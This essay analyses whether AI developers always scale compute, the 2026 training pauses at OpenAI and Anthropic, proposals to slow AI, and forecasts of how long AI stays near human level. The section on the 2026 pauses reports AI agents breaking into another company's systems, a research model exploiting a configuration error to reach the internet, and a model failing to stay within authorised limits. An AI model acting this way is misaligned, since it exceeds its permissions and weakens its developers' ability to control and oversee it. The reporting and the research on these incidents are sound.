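The likely reason is that *post-training* improved models more for the same amount of compute. This is the training, including reinforcement learning, that follows *pretraining*, the long first stage of learning to predict text. Developers had previously used very little compute for post-training. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1. Doubling the pretraining takes another 100 units, while increasing the post-training tenfold takes only 9 more. If both add the same amount of ability, the developer should increase the post-training. It could also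 pretrain a smaller model with 50 units, use 10 for post-training, and end up with a better model for 60 units in total. A smaller model also costs less to run.

This advantage shrinks as developers use it. Once post-training takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in either is expensive. For that reason, Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders have had little data since then to check this prediction.

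The case shows that developers don't always make the next training run bigger. OpenAI was still trying to get the most ability from its compute in the time it had, so the case doesn't show a developer holding back.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change supports the instability argument, because a developer would behave this way if it expected a rival to scale regardless. But both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their work later that year.

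After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra still began to reach customers on 3 September.

A second pause followed later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them. Some work with AI agents continued in the meantime. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments so that OpenAI could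 find and fix weaknesses in them.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a newer model.

Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks during the summer. Its longest delay was to the release of its Mythos model, which it held back from February to June, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in October. He said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. But Anthropic's research teams were already using Mythos Preview in March, when the company surveyed them about their productivity, so the delay reduced sales without stopping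 the model from helping to build its successors.

In the clearest case of a developer postponing a large run, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will extend the delay if necessary.

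Existing models remained available. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News.

### How much did the six-week delay cost?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But at the recent rate of progress, the best models gain only about 6% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in six weeks. The loss from a delay that long is probably even smaller, because research continues in the meantime. If methods improve threefold a year, the delayed run will get about 13% more out of the same chips.

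Outsiders can't easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its chips for post-training anyway. The GPT-5 case makes this plausible.

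There is some evidence that the delay is real. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month". As Tech Trenches accepts, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so something probably was delayed. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors and cost it revenue.

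Anthropic's delay could make sense even for a company that cared only about profit, because anyone who steals a model's weights gets the result of a run that may have cost billions of dollars. If a run costs $10 billion and six weeks of security work lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points, that work protects $1 billion of the investment, before counting the harm a thief could do. So the delay is good evidence that developers don't always scale at once, but weaker evidence that they would give up much money for the safety of others.

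Dearnaley, in a comment on the same forum post, gives a reason why a company that fears disaster might still refuse to stop alone. If the company believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company leads and a 60% chance if a rival does, it will expect stopping alone to make a bad outcome more likely. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but every company can believe this about itself, in which case none of them will stop.

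### Who has called for a slower pace?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a similar case two months later. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

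They were not endorsing a halt. Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean stopping training or technical progress. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment. Gaining one year would take nearly nine six-week delays.

In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also hopes Anthropic's example will lead competitors to adopt better safety practices. He accepts that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, although being ahead also speeds up the field.

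Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. He adds that it could set an example from second place. Amodei partly concedes this in a footnote, saying the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, it is a weak reason for staying in front.

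### What have governments done?

Governments have so far asked for safeguards more than for delay. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes policymakers in September as struggling to agree on how to balance safety with innovation. President Trump said that month that the United States would not slow down. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

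Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law. UA.News reports that the law would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before release. A regulator could also block the release of a model that was too dangerous. Lotz wrote on 30 November that pressure for new restrictions was building in Washington, where the balance of power was about to shift, but that states had so far led AI regulation. In early December, the federal limits were still proposals.

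One proposal would limit the speed of self-improvement. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment that exempts safety and security research.

Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra work the new one would have made possible. If the new model would make research 20% more productive, they lose about 3 days' work at their previous pace in a 14-day wait, and 18 in a 90-day wait. If it would double productivity, they lose 90 days' work in the 90-day wait, so the limit would slow research most when self-improvement is strongest.

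It would do much less to stop developers from scaling, because a larger training run doesn't need the new model's help. To keep AI near human level, a law would also have to limit compute or capability directly. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would cover both scaling and self-improvement, but a regulator would need a reliable measure of intelligence above the human level, which doesn't exist yet.

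### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down on its own without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might stay about the same.

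Limits on compute would reduce the lead more, but perhaps by less than expected. On Ho and colleagues' scale, halving a developer's training compute lowers its capability by about 0.12, which is how much the best models improve in two and a half months. A 90% cut would set the developer back by about eight and a half months, which is more than the present lead. This calculation leaves out the effect of running fewer experiments, which would add to the loss every year.

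This weakens one of the main reasons for refusing to wait, at least for moderate limits. But ChinaTalk's estimates are about countries, and a company also has domestic rivals to worry about. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so one of them could lose its position by making a cut that barely affects the national lead. A rule that applied to all of them would avoid that problem.

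### At once, or wherever it pays best?

Developers' decisions in 2025 and 2026 show that they do not always scale as soon as they can. OpenAI probably made GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have postponed training that they could afford. The record better fits a weaker premise, that developers keep adding compute while it is profitable and use it wherever they expect the best return, whether that is a larger training run, more post-training, more experiments or serving more customers.

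Anything a developer does can be described afterwards as the most profitable choice, so the weaker premise means something only if it rules some outcomes out. If it is true, developers shouldn't leave many chips idle for long, total spending on compute should keep growing, and a pause in one kind of work should mostly move compute to another. Anthropic's continued research and OpenAI's security tests during their pauses are consistent with this, though neither company has published how it used its chips. If a developer put off a clearly profitable training run for a year while its rivals went ahead, that would be strong evidence against the premise, but the training delays in 2026 lasted only weeks.

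The instability argument can work with the weaker premise only if at least one of the most profitable uses of compute makes AI more capable, as post-training did in 2025.

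## How long would AI stay near human level?

If developers keep adding compute wherever it helps most, a human-level AI will keep improving even if it never works on its own design. Estimates of how long it would take to become superintelligent range from a few months to several decades.

### How long did programs take in chess and Go?

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to champion, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. The group also estimated how long this took in Go, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and in draughts, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). It also looked at the video game StarCraft and at ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

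| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than the best player | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner | About level with the champion | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner | Better than the best player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Strong professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The times differ partly because the ranges differ. On ImageNet, the range covers only what a person gains from training. In chess, it runs from a rating of about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record for a person. A typical adult plays chess about as well as a beginner, so programs took almost the whole 49 years to get from the level of a typical adult to the top of the range. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary people are close to the best, at least in chess.

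Some tasks also leave little room to outperform the best human. In 1994, the draughts program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. AI Impacts notes that researchers solved the game in 2007 and found that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Tinsley hardly ever lost, so a program can't do much better than he did.

Progress took so long mainly because people had to find the right methods. Go programs stayed weak for decades because nobody had a good way to choose which moves to examine. Once DeepMind had one, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in about 36 hours of training. If developers already have a method that can take AI well past human level, the length of one long training run is a better guide than the decades Go took. If they need a new method, AI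 could stay near human level for as long as it takes to find one.

Computing power also grew more slowly then. At 1.5-fold a year, compute per dollar rises about 425-million-fold in 49 years. Effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, which would produce the same increase in less than nine years. That estimate is probably too short for a fair comparison with chess, because programmers also improved their algorithms during those 49 years.

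Five tasks are a small sample, and adding more is hard. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a project that set out to measure these times for more tasks but changed direction, mostly for practical reasons. Researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so there was no record of when those programs passed an average person.

Recent progress in mathematics has been much faster. The best model solved about 5% of the research-level problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in between and now uses 43 problems instead of 50. A typical person would solve none of them, so AI was already far beyond human level in mathematics when it scored 5%, and those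 14 months cover only the upper part of the human range.

AI may also be catching up in research taste. In August 2026, AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But in October, OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most of the longer research tasks without help.

### When is an uneven AI at human level?

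AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so there may never be a year when it is merely human-level. The table gives made-up dates for four abilities.

| Ability | Passes a typical person | Passes the best experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2023 | 2027 |
| Programming | 2024 | 2028 |
| Managing a year-long project | 2029 | 2033 |
| Learning a new job by doing it | 2031 | 2037 |

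If human level means passing a typical person at all four, AI reaches it in 2031 and passes the best experts at all four in 2037. By 2031, it has already been better than the best mathematicians for four years. If three of the four are enough for both milestones, AI stays near human level from 2029 to 2033.

Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI as matching the median person at *most* cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as being superhuman at *virtually all* of them. By these definitions, the near-human stage in the example starts in 2029, when AI has passed a typical person at three abilities, and can't end before 2037. The slowest ability delays the end of the stage but not its start. The definitions therefore account for part of the time AI spends near human level.

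Continual learning could be one of the slow abilities. Genewein and colleagues also say that current models struggle to make robust decisions in environments that respond to their actions. They describe a possible *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learn mainly from concepts people have already formed, so they may be poor at forming new ones from raw data. Individual systems could then plateau near human level, although large groups of them might still go far beyond it.

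A weak ability matters less if stronger ones can make up for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, considers continual learning and learning from little data the two most plausible limits of current AI. But in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he doubts that AI needs either one to speed up AI research greatly. A developer could regularly update the model's weights with what thousands of working agents have learned. If the faster research then solved continual learning, the last date in the table would be earlier. This is plausible, but only if the AI's existing skills can help to build the missing ability.

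### What does tenfold growth a year imply?

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that trains a human-level AI can train a successor with ten times as much effective compute after one year and a thousand times as much after three. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion or any research by the AI. Genewein and colleagues place tenfold annual growth at the lower end of published estimates. With their higher figure for algorithmic efficiency, a tenfold increase takes about nine months.

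The length of the human-level stage is the number of tenfold increases needed to reach superintelligence, multiplied by the time each one takes. Nobody knows that number. Redwood Research estimated that each tenfold increase adds 15 IQ points, and Dearnaley estimated 50. The table applies both estimates to a gain of 40 points, from a typical person to Hall's research scientist, and to a gain of 100 points, which Dearnaley thinks is enough of a lead to win almost any contest of intelligence.

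| What keeps growing | 40 points, at 50 per tenfold | 40 points, at 15 | 100 points, at 50 | 100 points, at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware and methods (tenfold a year) | 10 months | 2.7 years | 2 years | 6.7 years |
| Hardware and methods (4.5-fold a year) | 15 months | 4.1 years | 3.1 years | 10 years |
| Hardware only (1.5-fold a year) | 4.5 years | 15 years | 11 years | 38 years |

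If investment stays level instead of growing, the stage lasts about 50% longer (second row). Uncertainty about how much ability a tenfold increase adds has a larger effect, changing every figure by a factor of more than three. The delays of several weeks that developers announced in 2026 would barely change the figures.

The stage lasts for decades only if methods also stop improving and each tenfold increase has little effect. Methods would probably improve more slowly if spending stopped growing, so the true figure would lie between the second and third rows.

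The table leaves out self-improvement, which could offset the loss of investment growth. If AI systems doing research double the pace of progress in methods, efficiency rises ninefold a year instead of threefold. With level spending, effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the 11.25-fold growth from all three factors without self-improvement. If AI contributes nothing to research but investment keeps growing, the first row still applies. AI would stay near human level for a long time only if both self-improvement and investment growth were slow.

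A developer can also reach superintelligence by running more copies. In the earlier example, copies that used ten times as many tokens as expected supplied about 45,000 person-years of work in a year, while the strict definition of superintelligence requires 200,000. If the cost of running them falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the developer could afford enough copies after about 13 months. If the copies needed a hundred times as many tokens as expected, reaching that number would take 2.7 years. This calculation includes only hours of work, not how able each copy is.

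If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, a developer could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one it can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. But Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI may need much more compute per copy, which would offset some of the gain.

### When do forecasters start the clock?

Forecasts of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence are hard to compare because they use different start and end points. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, before most of the recent progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model of the transition that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.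 AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, gave a newer forecast in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026).

| Forecast | The clock starts when AI can | The clock stops when AI | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Do most jobs as well as a typical person | Greatly surpasses everyone in most jobs | 10% chance of under 2 years, 75% of under 30 |
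| Davidson | Do all human jobs | Is significantly superhuman | Under 1 year |
| Aschenbrenner | Do an AI researcher's job | Has made a decade's progress in algorithms | 1 year or less |
| *AI 2027* | Do all of a laboratory's coding | Is much better than the best people at every cognitive task | About 1 year |
| Lifland, to Filan | Do all of a laboratory's coding | Is much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task | Median of 2 years, 20% chance of over 10 |

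Only the survey measures from when AI reaches a typical person's level. The other forecasts start with an AI that can do skilled work, so they leave out any time AI spends between a typical person's ability and an expert's. But they could also start before AI is human-level at everything, because an AI that does all of a laboratory's coding might still be worse than a typical person at learning a new job.

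The end points are vague too. AI Futures Project tries to define its own precisely, as an AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the interview, Lifland used the median *human* instead, which makes a large difference. In chess, for example, Magnus Carlsen is rated 2839. If the median professional is rated 2500, a program needs a rating of 3517, which Stockfish just exceeds at 3545. If the median human is rated 800, a program needs 6917, far above any program's rating.

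It is also a mistake to estimate the time between two milestones by subtracting their median dates. Lifland's median is 2032 for an AI that automates coding and 2035 for one that matches top experts at virtually everything, but his median for the time between them is only 1.25 years. For example, suppose automated coding is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and the next milestone is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 10 years later. The median gap is 2 years, but the median of the nine possible dates for the next milestone is 2038, 6 years after the median date for automated coding. A few very long delays push back the next milestone's median date without changing the median gap.

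Small changes in wording can also change survey answers by decades. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but expected full automation of every occupation only in 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do their jobs. Any survey's exact figure for how long AI would stay near human level therefore deserves little weight.

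### Why do the forecasts disagree?

Davidson's forecast depends mainly on how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. He expected this transition to take about three years. If it requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, for example, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes four years, or less if AI speeds up the research along the way. In his model, AI therefore approaches human level gradually and then passes it quickly. But according to AI Futures Project, Davidson doesn't claim that the model works well after AI has automated all AI research. The same is true of GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that uses the same method. His forecast of less than a year for the period after human level is therefore weaker than his three-year forecast for the period before it.

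Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on whether research labour can replace experiments. Research has to go ten times as fast to make a decade of progress in one year. Under the formula for compute bottlenecks, that speedup requires a thousand times as much labour if ρ is −0.2, and no amount of labour is enough if ρ is −0.4.

AI Futures Project changed its forecast after revising its assumption about how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the speed of research took about 70% as long as the last. In the December 2025 model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months under the old assumption and 13 years under the new one. The project based the new assumption largely on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various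 measures, the same kind of evidence as the record in chess and Go.

The newer model doesn't predict a 13-year wait, because it also includes growth in compute and better coding. In some of its simulations, the feedback loop stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers add more compute. Research taste alone produces ever faster doublings in only 38% of simulations, but with Lifland's assumptions, AI gets from automated coding to superintelligence within three years in 43% of simulations. This supports a central part of the instability argument, that scaling can bring AI to superintelligence when self-improvement stalls.

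Lifland raises the 43% to 60% by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thinks developers with a lot of AI labour would choose research that needs less compute. These adjustments are reasonable, but they mean much of the forecast comes from judgement rather than the model. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on how long the transition lasts than on when it begins. He also expected arguments about how to model the transition to matter more over the following year than new evidence.

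AI Futures Project's August 2026 update makes very fast transitions less likely because the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI before it can benefit from better methods. But Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves after seeing P-Zero Research's results. Another author, Brendan Halstead, separately adjusted the forecast time between automated coding and AI that matches top experts. He gave a 25% chance to unknown bottlenecks that would make this take at least six months, and he shortened many of the longest transitions to between two and ten years because AI might also speed up chip production. The group now says its forecasts assume developers go as fast as they technically can, so any deliberate slowdown would add to the forecast times.

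How long AI stays near human level may also depend on when it gets there. Lifland expects growth in compute to slow down a lot in the 2030s, so an AI that reached human level in 2028 could get its next tenfold increase in compute much sooner than one that reached it in 2038. Kokotajlo has suggested that a late arrival could make the transition extremely fast, because developers would have built up vast amounts of compute by then and the first methods to reach human level might use it inefficiently. Both could be right, since compute may be growing slowly by then while the existing stock of chips is large enough for a big one-time jump.

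The arrival date is very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing just one could move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether METR's time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. In its August update, AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the forecasters chose the inputs for all of them.

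The sceptics who expect decades mostly dispute when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is whether benchmark scores are a good measure of progress towards human-level AI. Someone who thinks they aren't can accept every recent result in mathematics and still expect a long wait.

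AI could reach human level late and still pass it quickly. But if benchmarks miss the abilities that matter most in real work, those abilities could also be slow to improve past human level. The 49 years in chess would then be a better guide than the 14 months on FrontierMath. OpenAI's figures for real research tasks are some evidence against this, since its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. However, a researcher's hardest problems take months or years, and nobody has comparable figures for those.
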